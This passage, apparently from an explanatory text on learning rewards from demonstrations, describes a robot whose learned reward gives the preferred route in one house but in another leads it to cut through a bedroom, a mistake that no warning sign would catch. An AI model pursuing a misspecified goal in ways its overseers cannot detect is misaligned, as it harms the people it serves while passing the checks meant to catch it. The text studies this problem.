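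The choice of simulator matters as much as the optimisation. In the first house, optimising the mud reward produces the long route, which the demonstrator prefers. The mistake appears only in a house where the robot can avoid mud by entering the bedroom. Neither warning sign would appear there, because the bedroom route has four steps and no mud, well within the range of the demonstrations. To notice the mistake, somebody who knows that the bedroom matters has to see the robot go in.
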